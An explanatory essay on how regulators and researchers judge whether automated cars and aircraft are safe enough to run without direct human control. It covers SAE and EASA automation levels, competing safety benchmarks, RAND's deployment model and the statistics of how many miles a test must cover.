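# Proving automated cars and aircraft safe enough to operate without direct human control

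## What it means to remove the human from the controls

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or aircraft in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving or flying. For most of the technology's history, a person has stayed at the controls. Cruise control holds a car's speed while the driver steers, and an autopilot holds an aircraft's course while the pilots monitor it. Some developers now want to run vehicles with nobody at the controls. Some taxis already carry passengers without a driver, but airliners still fly with two pilots.

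The main argument for removing the human is that if a company can prove its machine drives or flies safely enough, regulators have no good reason to keep requiring a driver or a pilot. People disagree about nearly every part of this argument, starting with how safe is safe enough. The argument also depends on a shared understanding of what removing the human means, which needs careful definition. A driverless taxi may still have a person in an office telling it what to do about a bag lying in the road. Engineers and regulators have built two scales that help here, one for cars and one for aviation, and they classify machines by different criteria.

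### Who acts when something fails

The levels for cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The document starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, but not choosing the destination. The task consists of steering, changing speed, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling.

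At Level 0 the person does all of this. Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0, because it acts only for a moment. At Level 1 a system handles either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver does the rest and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole task while it is running, and SAE International calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 5 system has no special limits on where or when it can do this. A Level 3 or Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, weather, speeds and traffic for which its makers designed it. One example in the document is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

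For the question of removing the human, how capable the software is matters less than who handles the "fallback", the response needed when a part fails and the car starts pulling to the left, for example, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

In SAE International's Level 2 example, a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull to one side in stop-and-go traffic. The driver, who is supposed to be watching, notices the drift and either corrects it or switches the feature off, with no grace period. In a similar Level 1 example, a camera fails, the steering feature shuts itself off, and the driver has to start steering again immediately.

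When a front tyre bursts on a car driving at Level 3, the person in the driver's seat is not watching the road and has no duty to, but feels the pull, takes the wheel and steers onto the shoulder. SAE International calls this person the fallback-ready user and requires only "receptivity", which it compares to noticing a fire alarm that one had not been monitoring. Some faults, such as a dead radar sensor, cannot be felt, so the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. If nobody responds, the car may brake to a halt in its lane as a last resort. Some Level 3 systems can park the car when there is an empty shoulder, but they are still Level 3 because they need the person when there isn't one.

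If the same brake caliper failure happens at Level 4, the system detects the drift, corrects it and keeps driving with reduced capability until it reaches what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, or a safe stop. That can mean halting in the lane, pulling off the road or driving back to the depot. Nobody on board has to do anything. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger, and the manufacturer may lock them out of the controls to reduce the risk of a crash.

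*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE document, gives the rule of thumb that if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving. This works well for Level 2 and Level 4, but it is awkward for Level 3, where the person may look away from the road and must still take over when the car requests it. A better test here is direct human control, which means that a person can steer, brake or fly the vehicle in real time and has the job of doing so when needed. By that test, a Level 3 car still has a human in control, as a backup, and a Level 4 car does not.

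SAE International's levels describe roles in driving and set no performance requirements, so they don't measure safety. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and a Level 4 taxi that crashed every week would still be Level 4. When a company announces a Level 4 car, the public learns who is responsible for stopping it, but not how well it stops. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 4 in a car park. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the ISO counterpart of the SAE document, is marked for revision in its catalogue entry, so the wording may change.

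### Who decides and who can override

A car in trouble can usually pull over, but an airliner at cruising height has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so the idea of a safe stop does not apply well to aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and writes aviation safety rules for the EU, classifies artificial intelligence (AI) by authority instead. Its levels are best understood as describing who makes a decision and who can override it.

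EASA set out Levels 1A to 3B in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). EASA's (2026) summary for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities includes a Level 0 below them.

| EASA level | Who decides | Who can override |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody: the system gathers and analyses information in the background | The question does not arise |
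| 1A | The person, using information that the system has improved | The person has full authority |
| 1B | The person, with the system suggesting options | The person has full authority |
| 2A | The person, or the system under the person's direction | The person, at every decision and every action |
| 2B | The person and the system, each taking some decisions | The person, at every action |
| 3A | The system | The person, after an alert, where safety or security requires it |
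| 3B | The system | Nobody |

The concept paper gives examples for the middle rows. A system that proposes a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes, is at Level 1B. A system that lands the aircraft automatically is at Level 2A, provided the pilot can still break off the landing and climb away. Level 2B covers a "virtual co-pilot" that talks with the human pilot, keeps track of the same situation and swaps tasks with the pilot during the flight.

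The large step is from Level 2B to Level 3A. At Level 2, the pilot can intervene in any action the system takes, and EASA regards the pilot as accountable for the operation, as today. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act. At Level 3A, a person watches from a distance and can override only selected decisions. EASA accepts that it will have to reconsider who is accountable when the system has this much authority.

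The same level number means different things on the SAE and EASA scales. At SAE Level 3 a person stays ready to take the wheel, while at EASA Level 3 no pilot is flying or standing by to fly. A driverless taxi with remote staff, which is SAE Level 4, probably comes closest to EASA Level 3A. A car's SAE level changes during a journey as the driver turns features on and off, whereas EASA assigns an aviation system one fixed level, the highest its capabilities reach. EASA's 2024 scale applies only to systems with a machine-learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. It excludes conventional autopilots, which follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, even if they handle most of the flight.

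### Control can end while oversight continues

Both scales allow for people who have a role but are not at the controls. Human oversight is the broad term for any arrangement by which people monitor, correct or stop an automated system, including remotely or after the event. Direct control is one way to keep a machine in check, and other ways can continue after it ends.

A car can drive without direct human control and still rely on a person to correct its judgement. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle with no driver stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and sends an instruction to proceed. The automated system does all the steering and braking, including when the vehicle drives over the bag.

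In EASA's aircraft example of Level 3A, one operator supervises a fleet of drones and terminates the flight of one of them after receiving an alert about it. Nobody was flying that drone, and nobody could have flown thirty of them at once. The operator has cruder control than a pilot but, in one respect, more power than the remote assistant in the car example, who only helps a stopped car get moving again.

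A person who drives a car from a desk, using a steering wheel and a live video feed, still controls it directly. SAE International calls this remote driving and states that it is not driving automation. A company that says it has no driver in the car may therefore still have someone driving it remotely.

Human oversight varies in how much protection it gives. A regulator who reads crash reports six months later is exercising oversight, but too late to save anyone in those crashes. In its summary for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks whether the human's role is realistic when things go wrong. EASA has begun to outline how human oversight could work at Level 3, where no pilot is there to catch a mistake.

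### The argument in four steps

With those distinctions in place, the argument from safety to an empty driver's seat or cockpit looks like this:

1. Human control is required because it protects people.
2. This automated system meets a stated safety standard.
3. The evidence that it does so is good enough.
4. No other reason requires human control.

Therefore the system may operate without direct human control.

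The conclusion concerns only direct control, so someone could accept it and still demand remote staff, data recorders and a regulator with the power to ground the fleet. It also applies only within the ODD that the evidence covers, so a good record in dry, sunny suburbs does not show that the system is safe to drive in snow.

Each step is disputed. Critics can raise two objections to step 1. The first is that people at the controls also cause accidents, which is presumably why SAE International allows a Level 4 car to lock passengers out of its controls. This objection doesn't help defenders of human control, because a rule that fails to protect anyone loses its purpose even sooner. The second is that protection was never the rule's only purpose, which leads to step 4.

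The disagreement on step 2 is over what standard the system must meet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the United Nations' new rules for automated driving require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA instead says an AI system should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. Neither comparison quite settles whether to remove the human. A machine might drive better than a person driving alone and still do worse than the same machine with an alert person ready to take over. Perhaps few people stay that alert in practice, and fewer still after hours of waiting to be needed. That has to be tested, because showing that a machine is safer than a human driver doesn't by itself show that adding a human would make it no safer.

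Step 3 is hard because the worst accidents are rare, so a short record without one is weak evidence of safety. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, says it has a better crash record than human drivers, but researchers disagree about how broadly that comparison applies. In aviation, an EASA study did not find enough evidence that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two.

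Step 4 is the only step that no number of test miles can establish. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, mixes safety with responsibility in its case for human control. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers, with "full oversight and ultimate responsibility always", and cautions against giving AI operational authority "at the current level of technological maturity". The objection about maturity concerns safety, and better technology with better evidence could answer it. That would not satisfy the demand for human responsibility "always", because someone who thinks a human being must answer for every landing will not change their mind when the accident rate falls. EASA hasn't settled the question of responsibility either. It suggests that authorities ask, among other things, who remains responsible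 for the decision or action when advanced automation is used.

### Where the two sectors stand in late 2026

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities in the United States and China. They operate at SAE Level 4 within mapped service areas, and remote staff support them. In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, with backing from major car markets including China, the EU, Japan and the United States. According to UN News, manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems, record safety-relevant data and keep reporting on how their vehicles perform after launch. These requirements provide human oversight without putting a driver back in the car. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they can apply to vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals.

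Airlines must still put two pilots on the flight deck of a large passenger aircraft, and the rules on AI in aviation are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, covering Levels 1 and 2, where a human can still override everything. A second proposal, adapting the framework to each branch of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). For Level 3, EASA (2026) released a draft of a new issue of its concept paper in June, exploring operations in which the human is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. The draft is exploratory guidance and does not allow airlines to remove a pilot from the cockpit.

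## How safe is safe enough

Step 2 of the argument is that the machine meets a stated safety standard. Regulators, companies and critics have proposed at least six such standards. Most compare the machine with people, but which people varies. Under the others, a regulator judges whether the remaining risk is reasonable, or whether the maker could have reduced it further at a sensible cost. A car can meet one standard and fail another, so calling it "safe enough" means little without specifying the standard.

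### Better than the average driver

The simplest standard is that the machine should kill or injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on average. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the average as about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. A machine as safe as the average American driver would therefore kill about 2.6 times as many people per mile as the average British driver.

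Driving safety also varies a lot within the United States. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and probably the best-known critic of the industry's safety claims, gave three examples in a talk (Koopman, 2024). Death rates per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between states, a 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times more safely than a 16-year-old, and 28% of deaths involve drivers under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

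That last figure shows that the average driver is a low standard. If impaired drivers cover only a small share of the miles, excluding deaths that involve them lowers the US death rate from 1.35 to roughly 0.97. A machine 10% safer than the average driver would have a rate of about 1.22, making it about 25% more dangerous than sober drivers.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published the best-known formal version of this comparison. Its second rule, quoted by Koopman and Widen, is that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this "a positive balance of risks", and engineers now call it positive risk balance. Under the third rule, society can accept risks that technology cannot remove, provided the balance is positive. The German car industry has since adopted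 the idea as its main guide to acceptable safety.

A fair risk balance has to compare like with like. In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, a company tests a new car with many safety features on empty city streets in good weather. It then compares the results with an average that includes 12-year-old cars, snow, dangerous country roads and drunk drivers. The new car would look safer than average even if its software drove badly.

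They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet, and the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car might be safer with a person driving and the braking feature left on. In that case the automation has made the car less safe, but the gain from automatic braking hides the added risk.

### The careful and competent driver

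British law sets its benchmark above the average human driver. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make the safety of authorised vehicles "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until that statement takes effect.

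A fleet of careful robotaxis could meet the first aim but fail the second. If rides were so cheap that people travelled much more, or gave up buses and trains, road deaths could rise even though each mile had become safer.

The wording resembles existing criminal law, which treats driving as careless when it falls below what a competent and careful driver would do. The government's legal advisers, the Law Commissions, had consulted on two alternatives, requiring the system to match a driver who never causes an at-fault accident or to be safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When ministers later proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation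 on the draft statement. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

The department's draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The department argues that this is still above the average, which includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. PACTS (2024), a British road-safety body, called the Act's wording a high standard.

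Nobody has a precise definition of a careful and competent driver. Participants in the department's workshops described one by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a sensible speed, and rarely by crash rates. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British draft follows the behavioural approach, with ten principles that include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with vulnerable road users.

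Some respondents wanted a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this mainly because early fleets will be too small to prove a statistical claim, and because crash figures arrive after the authorisation decision. It expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be, collectively, as safe as careful drivers.

When a person passes a driving test, the examiner can assume they have many abilities the test never checked, such as recognising a child in a Halloween costume. A machine that drives just as smoothly on the test may not have that ability. The department accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks from human drivers, and the Act requires a yearly check on how the fleet performs, but this check finds problems only after they have reached the road.

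### Unreasonable risk and reasonable cost

The UN rules of June 2026 set both a limit on risk and a human benchmark. The version for vehicle approval is listed as Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", UN News reports. The system must also provide safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", according to the draft quoted by the Department for Transport. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes these two requirements as a central principle of the companion global technical regulation, which the drafting group approved in January.

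*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft does contain broad ones, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is reasonable, and the authority must decide whether it agrees.

Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* raises a good objection to relying on unreasonable risk alone. It explains that US regulators usually apply the idea through recalls, which need a specific defect. Regulators can recall a car whose steering wheel falls off, but they do not recall one that crashes more than others for no identifiable reason. Koopman's example is a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. No single fault would justify a recall, yet the roads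 could be more dangerous than they are now. The UN rules close this gap on paper by adding a comparison with a careful driver, although an authority would still have to measure the difference.

The EU has gone further towards a number. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, its rules for approving fully automated vehicles, includes an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in every ten million hours. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. Dividing by speed turns the figure into a rate per mile. At an average of 30 miles an hour:

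10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, or 0.33 per 100 million miles

This is about a quarter of the US rate of 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, and a little more than a quarter of the 2024 rate of around 1.2. It is roughly two-thirds of the British average. The allowable rate per mile also depends on speed. A shuttle averaging 15 miles an hour could have 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles and still meet the hourly figure, while a car averaging 60 would have to stay below 0.17.

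Another British principle, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", requires a company to keep making its product safer until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Koopman and Widen call this the main British criterion for acceptable risk, although Parliament chose a different test for automated vehicles. Because this principle involves no comparison with human drivers, a robotaxi ten times safer than a person would fail if a cheap software fix could prevent some of the remaining deaths. But a dangerous machine with no affordable fixes left might pass, so British safety regulators usually add an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost.

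The usual test in aviation is an equivalent level of safety. When an aircraft design does not fully comply with a rule, the manufacturer can show that other features make the aircraft just as safe. New ways of operating must likewise be at least as safe as the ones they replace. Like the average-driver standard, this test uses human performance as a baseline, but it is much harder to pass. The average for drivers includes drunk drivers and teenagers, while a cockpit with one pilot must be as safe as one with two trained professionals who check each other's work. Aviation also has numerical failure targets, as strict as one per billion flight hours for the worst failures.

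### Deploying early or waiting

A stricter standard has its own drawback, because people keep dying in ordinary cars while developers improve the automated ones. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated the deaths caused by this delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

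*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model in which the user chooses how fast traffic grows, how quickly people adopt automated cars, how safe those cars are at first and how fast they improve. The user also sets whether older automated cars can be upgraded, whether automation makes people travel more and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model uses these settings, none of which it predicts, to estimate deaths for each year, with and without automated cars.

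RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that the researchers examined:

| | Deploy early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Launch year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Safety later | About 90% better by 2035 | Nearly perfect throughout |
| Time to reach 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
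| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the better cars faster. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term under any of the conditions the researchers tried. Early deployment saved more lives in the short term under nearly all of them, according to the passage that Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes from the report.

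If automated cars are already safer than the drivers they replace and only get better, putting more of them on the road sooner will usually save lives, so the direction of this result is less surprising than its size. The model is more useful for showing how many additional deaths a delay could cause and what that number depends on.

How safe automated cars should be before they are widely deployed depends a lot on how they improve. Kalra and Groves argued that cars improve by driving, so a small test fleet would improve slowly. They said that waiting could roughly match early deployment if cars improved quickly without being widely used, but they found this implausible. Waymo's record is some evidence against their view. The Department for Transport cites company research reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, a tiny distance compared with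 the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. If the finding holds up and extends to deaths, at least one developer has made large gains without mass deployment. Waiting could still do harm, because each year of delay leaves human drivers on the road.

Koopman and Widen object to exposing people to more danger now in return for a safer future, because the people who die in the early years are not the ones who benefit, and the benefits may never arrive. This objection is strongest against launching cars that are worse than human drivers, but Kalra and Groves's policy starts with cars that are 10% better.

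In practice, though, nobody can tell at launch whether a car is 10% safer or 10% more dangerous than a human driver. Kalra herself said there was no accepted way to check when a car has reached a given level of safety. A rule that allows cars 10% safer than human drivers will therefore also allow some that are wrongly believed to be that safe. A higher threshold leaves more room for error. This uncertainty, which depends on what evidence a company can collect before launch, seems to me a stronger reason for caution than any dispute about the simulated futures.

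Kalra thought the right threshold lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She did not conclude that regulators should approve every car that beats the average, and she warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. RAND disclosed that her husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report, which was peer-reviewed.

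### When total deaths fall and pedestrian deaths rise

The RAND model counts deaths regardless of who dies. Koopman thinks this leaves out much of what people mean by safety. He accepts that automated cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but treats that as one requirement among several. Another is that the cars should not shift risk onto an identifiable group, such as pedestrians, children or road workers.

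Koopman puts US road deaths at about 40,000 a year, and 7,522 pedestrians died in 2022. Suppose automated cars replaced all human drivers, raising pedestrian deaths by 40% but cutting all other road deaths by 60%.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,500 | 10,500 | +3,000 |
| Everyone else | 32,500 | 13,000 | −19,500 |
| Total | 40,000 | 23,500 | −16,500 |

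These cars would easily pass a test based on total deaths. They would probably violate the sixth principle in the British draft, that vehicle makers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". They would certainly violate the recommendation of a 2020 European Commission ethics report, which Koopman and Widen cite, that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm than before. Under the UN test, someone would have to decide whether 3,000 extra pedestrian deaths are unreasonable when 19,500 other people survive.

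Preventing the extra pedestrian deaths is a harder choice if it raises the total number of deaths. Suppose the cars brake much earlier around pedestrians, and the sudden stops cause more rear-end collisions. Pedestrian deaths return to 7,500 a year, but deaths among everyone else rise from 13,000 to 17,000. The total is now 24,500, which is 1,000 more than before the fix. Koopman would accept this kind of tradeoff. He writes that acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other requirements, and that the totals can improve from there.

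A defender of the lower total can reply that most people both walk and ride, so their overall risk matters most, and the original cars cut that by 41% for a typical person. With these numbers, only someone who faces more than 60% of their road risk on foot ends up worse off, and the national average is about 19%. This is a serious reply, but the people it leaves out are disproportionately those who cannot drive or cannot afford to ride, and their risk would rise to make passengers safer.

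Another problem is deciding what counts as a group. If the groups are small enough, such as elderly cyclists in the rain, some group will do worse by chance alone. A strict rule against any increase in risk would therefore block almost every new vehicle. The British draft avoids this by covering only disproportionate increases, and Koopman by objecting only to substantive ones, but both leave a regulator to decide which increases qualify.

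Koopman's other main requirement is that the car should not drive negligently. Koopman and Widen argue that if a car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, its good record elsewhere is no defence. They write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Courts judge human drivers by what they did in the particular case, and Koopman and Widen want the manufacturer to answer for its computer driver in the same way.

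Koopman and Widen also do not want companies to excuse crashes by blaming other drivers. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may get hit from behind twice as often as a human driver, even if the other driver is legally at fault every time. They would therefore require the machine to do better than human drivers on both total crashes and crashes where it is at fault.

Machines and people make different mistakes. The Department for Transport expects some automated driving to look unlike human driving, and it calls zero collisions unrealistic. A machine that prevents thousands of drunk-driving deaths will probably cause a few crashes that any sober person would have avoided. If each of those crashes were enough to take it off the road, the drunk-driving deaths would resume. Koopman's requirements are easier to defend as rules for fixing patterns, such as repeatedly passing stopped school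 buses, than as grounds for banning a car after any single crash. He mostly presents them that way, and he says that once a car meets all of them, nobody should hold it back for being imperfect.

### Whether human driving is too low a bar

Other critics think human drivers are too low a standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts a study in which Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers, but still calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. It favors a comparison with public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers. Koopman similarly says that deaths per person are a better measure than deaths per mile. One of his readers replied that extra trips also have value, and that society does not ban every journey that adds some risk.

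Tingvall and Lie discuss a more radical alternative in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*. Road planners usually weigh safety against other costs and benefits, but a predefined limit on risk would make safety a condition that the whole road system has to meet. An automated car would have to stay within that limit, however badly people drive.

Several respondents told the British government that "careful and competent" is an unambitious standard for a machine that has better sensors than a person and doesn't need sleep. Human driving may also improve. The government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65% by 2035, so a car that only matches today's drivers could compare poorly with human drivers within a decade.

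The department replied that nobody has defined a standard above "careful and competent", and that the behaviours people suggested for a higher standard were mostly the same as for the lower one. That objection is fair, but it applies almost as well to "careful and competent", which the department could define only by listing behaviours. The department also expects that a higher standard would add to the international requirements and delay the benefits. RAND made the same argument about delay, and it has the same weakness here, since it depends on the cars waiting for approval being safer.

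### How much safer the public wants the machines to be

The public tends to ask for more safety than regulators do. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, which Koopman and Widen cite, respondents could tolerate automated cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but the cars had to be about a hundred times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable. In a 2021 paper, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan traced such demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's common belief that they drive better than average. People who believe this have little reason to switch to a car that is merely safer than the average driver.

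Converting the proposals to the same unit, with the US average of 1.35 as the starting point, shows how far apart they are:

| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Average US driver | 1.35 |
| 10% better (RAND's early deployment) | 1.22 |
| US average without alcohol and drug deaths (rough) | 0.97 |
| Average UK driver | 0.52 |
| 75% better (RAND's first waiting policy) | 0.34 |
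| EU indicative figure, at 30 miles an hour | 0.33 |
| Four to five times as safe (tolerable in the survey) | 0.27 to 0.34 |
| 90% better (RAND's second waiting policy) | 0.14 |
| A hundred times as safe (broadly acceptable in the survey) | 0.01 |

The EU's figure is close to the level that survey respondents could tolerate, at least by American standards. The hundredfold improvement is a much stricter requirement, which would cut annual deaths on US roads from 40,000 to about 400.

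More recent British research suggests that people may accept a lower safety standard when they understand the comparison. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places and found moderate support for the careful and competent benchmark, with higher support when participants understood that it meant better than average. A report by DG Cities, which the department also cites, found that raising the standard above careful and competent could significantly increase support, even though many respondents did not prioritise safety. In the United States, Koopman cites an early-2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which a majority still feared self-driving vehicles.

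Survey answers like these are a weak guide to what people will do. Few people can picture the difference between a car that is four times as safe and one that is a hundred times as safe, and passengers in several cities already ride in driverless taxis without demanding either level of safety. But pedestrians who cross in front of those taxis have not chosen the risk as the passengers have, which is a reason to give the surveys some weight even where the taxis are popular.

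## How much driving or flying it takes to prove a low accident rate

Step 3 of the argument requires evidence that the machine meets whichever standard the regulator chooses. The most direct evidence is a long record with few deaths. But American roads have only one death per 74 million miles, so a single car could drive for a century without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the average driver.

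### Miles without a death

Let R be the death rate that a tester wants to rule out, in deaths per mile. If a car's true rate is R, its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − R, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)^n. For a very small R, this is almost exactly e^(−Rn), where e is about 2.718.

So a car that is only as safe as R may still have a clean record by luck, but the chance of that shrinks as the miles add up. Testers usually want it down to 5% before they treat the clean record as evidence, which they call a confidence level, C, of 95%. That gives

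e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.00, so the number of miles is three divided by the rate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied this to the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance without a death.

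Confidence of 95% means that a car exactly as deadly as the benchmark would pass the test one time in twenty. It does not mean that a car which passes has a 95% probability of being safer than the benchmark, because that probability also depends on how safe the car was likely to be before the test. The 95% level is a convention. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would cut the required distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million.

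Stricter safety standards need longer records. These are the clean miles needed, at 95% confidence, for some of the benchmarks in the previous section:

| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 1.35 | 222 million |
| US average without alcohol and drug deaths (rough) | 0.97 | 309 million |
| Average UK driver | 0.52 | 576 million |
| EU indicative figure, at 30 miles an hour | 0.33 | 900 million |
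| A hundred times as safe as the average US driver | 0.0135 | 22 billion |

### Proving an improvement

A clean record of 275 million miles is evidence only that the car is no worse than the benchmark. Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. Suppose a fleet is truly 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and more than 11 billion to have an 80% chance. The 100-car fleet would take more than 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Over that distance it would kill about 99 people, where human drivers would kill about 124. Over fewer miles, a 20% difference could too easily be due to chance.

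If a fleet is only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance needed to prove it rises to 215 billion miles. If its death rate is close to the human one, measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, the distance over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

A more lenient standard requires fewer miles. If a regulator only wanted to know that the fleet was no more than 20% worse than human drivers, and the fleet was actually 20% better, the same formula gives about 2.8 billion miles. The gap to detect is twice as wide, so only a quarter as many miles are needed.

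All these figures are based on a fixed, known death rate for human driving, which makes the task look easier than it is. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was around 1.2 in 2024. If a company needs decades to finish its test, the benchmark may change in the meantime.

A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor asked why the calculation assumes only 100 vehicles, noting that Tesla sells over a million cars a year. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but miles driven with a supervising driver show how safe the car and driver are together, not the car alone. Testing 100,000 cars without drivers would be a mass deployment, exposing the public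 to the risk that the test was meant to measure beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulations that authorities revise as evidence comes in. They expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method.

### Fleets that have had fatal crashes

A large fleet will eventually have a fatal crash even if it drives very well, so the formula has to allow for some. We can calculate the expected number of fatal crashes, m, that would give the fleet a 5% chance of having as few as it did. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when events are rare and independent. For a fleet that has had one fatal crash, the chance of seeing one or none is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which equals 5% when m is 4.74.

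By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle ("rider-only" miles). The last column applies the limits to that distance.

| Fatal crashes seen | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to rule out 1.09 per 100 million | Upper limit per 100 million miles for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 1.75 |
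| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 2.32 |

With no fatal crashes, Waymo would have been about 4 million miles short of passing the simplest test. Which row applies depends on what counts as a fatal crash. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type Using the SGO Data* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis of these reports for NHTSA, counts a crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Under that rule a company can't keep a crash out of the count by having the system switch off just before impact.

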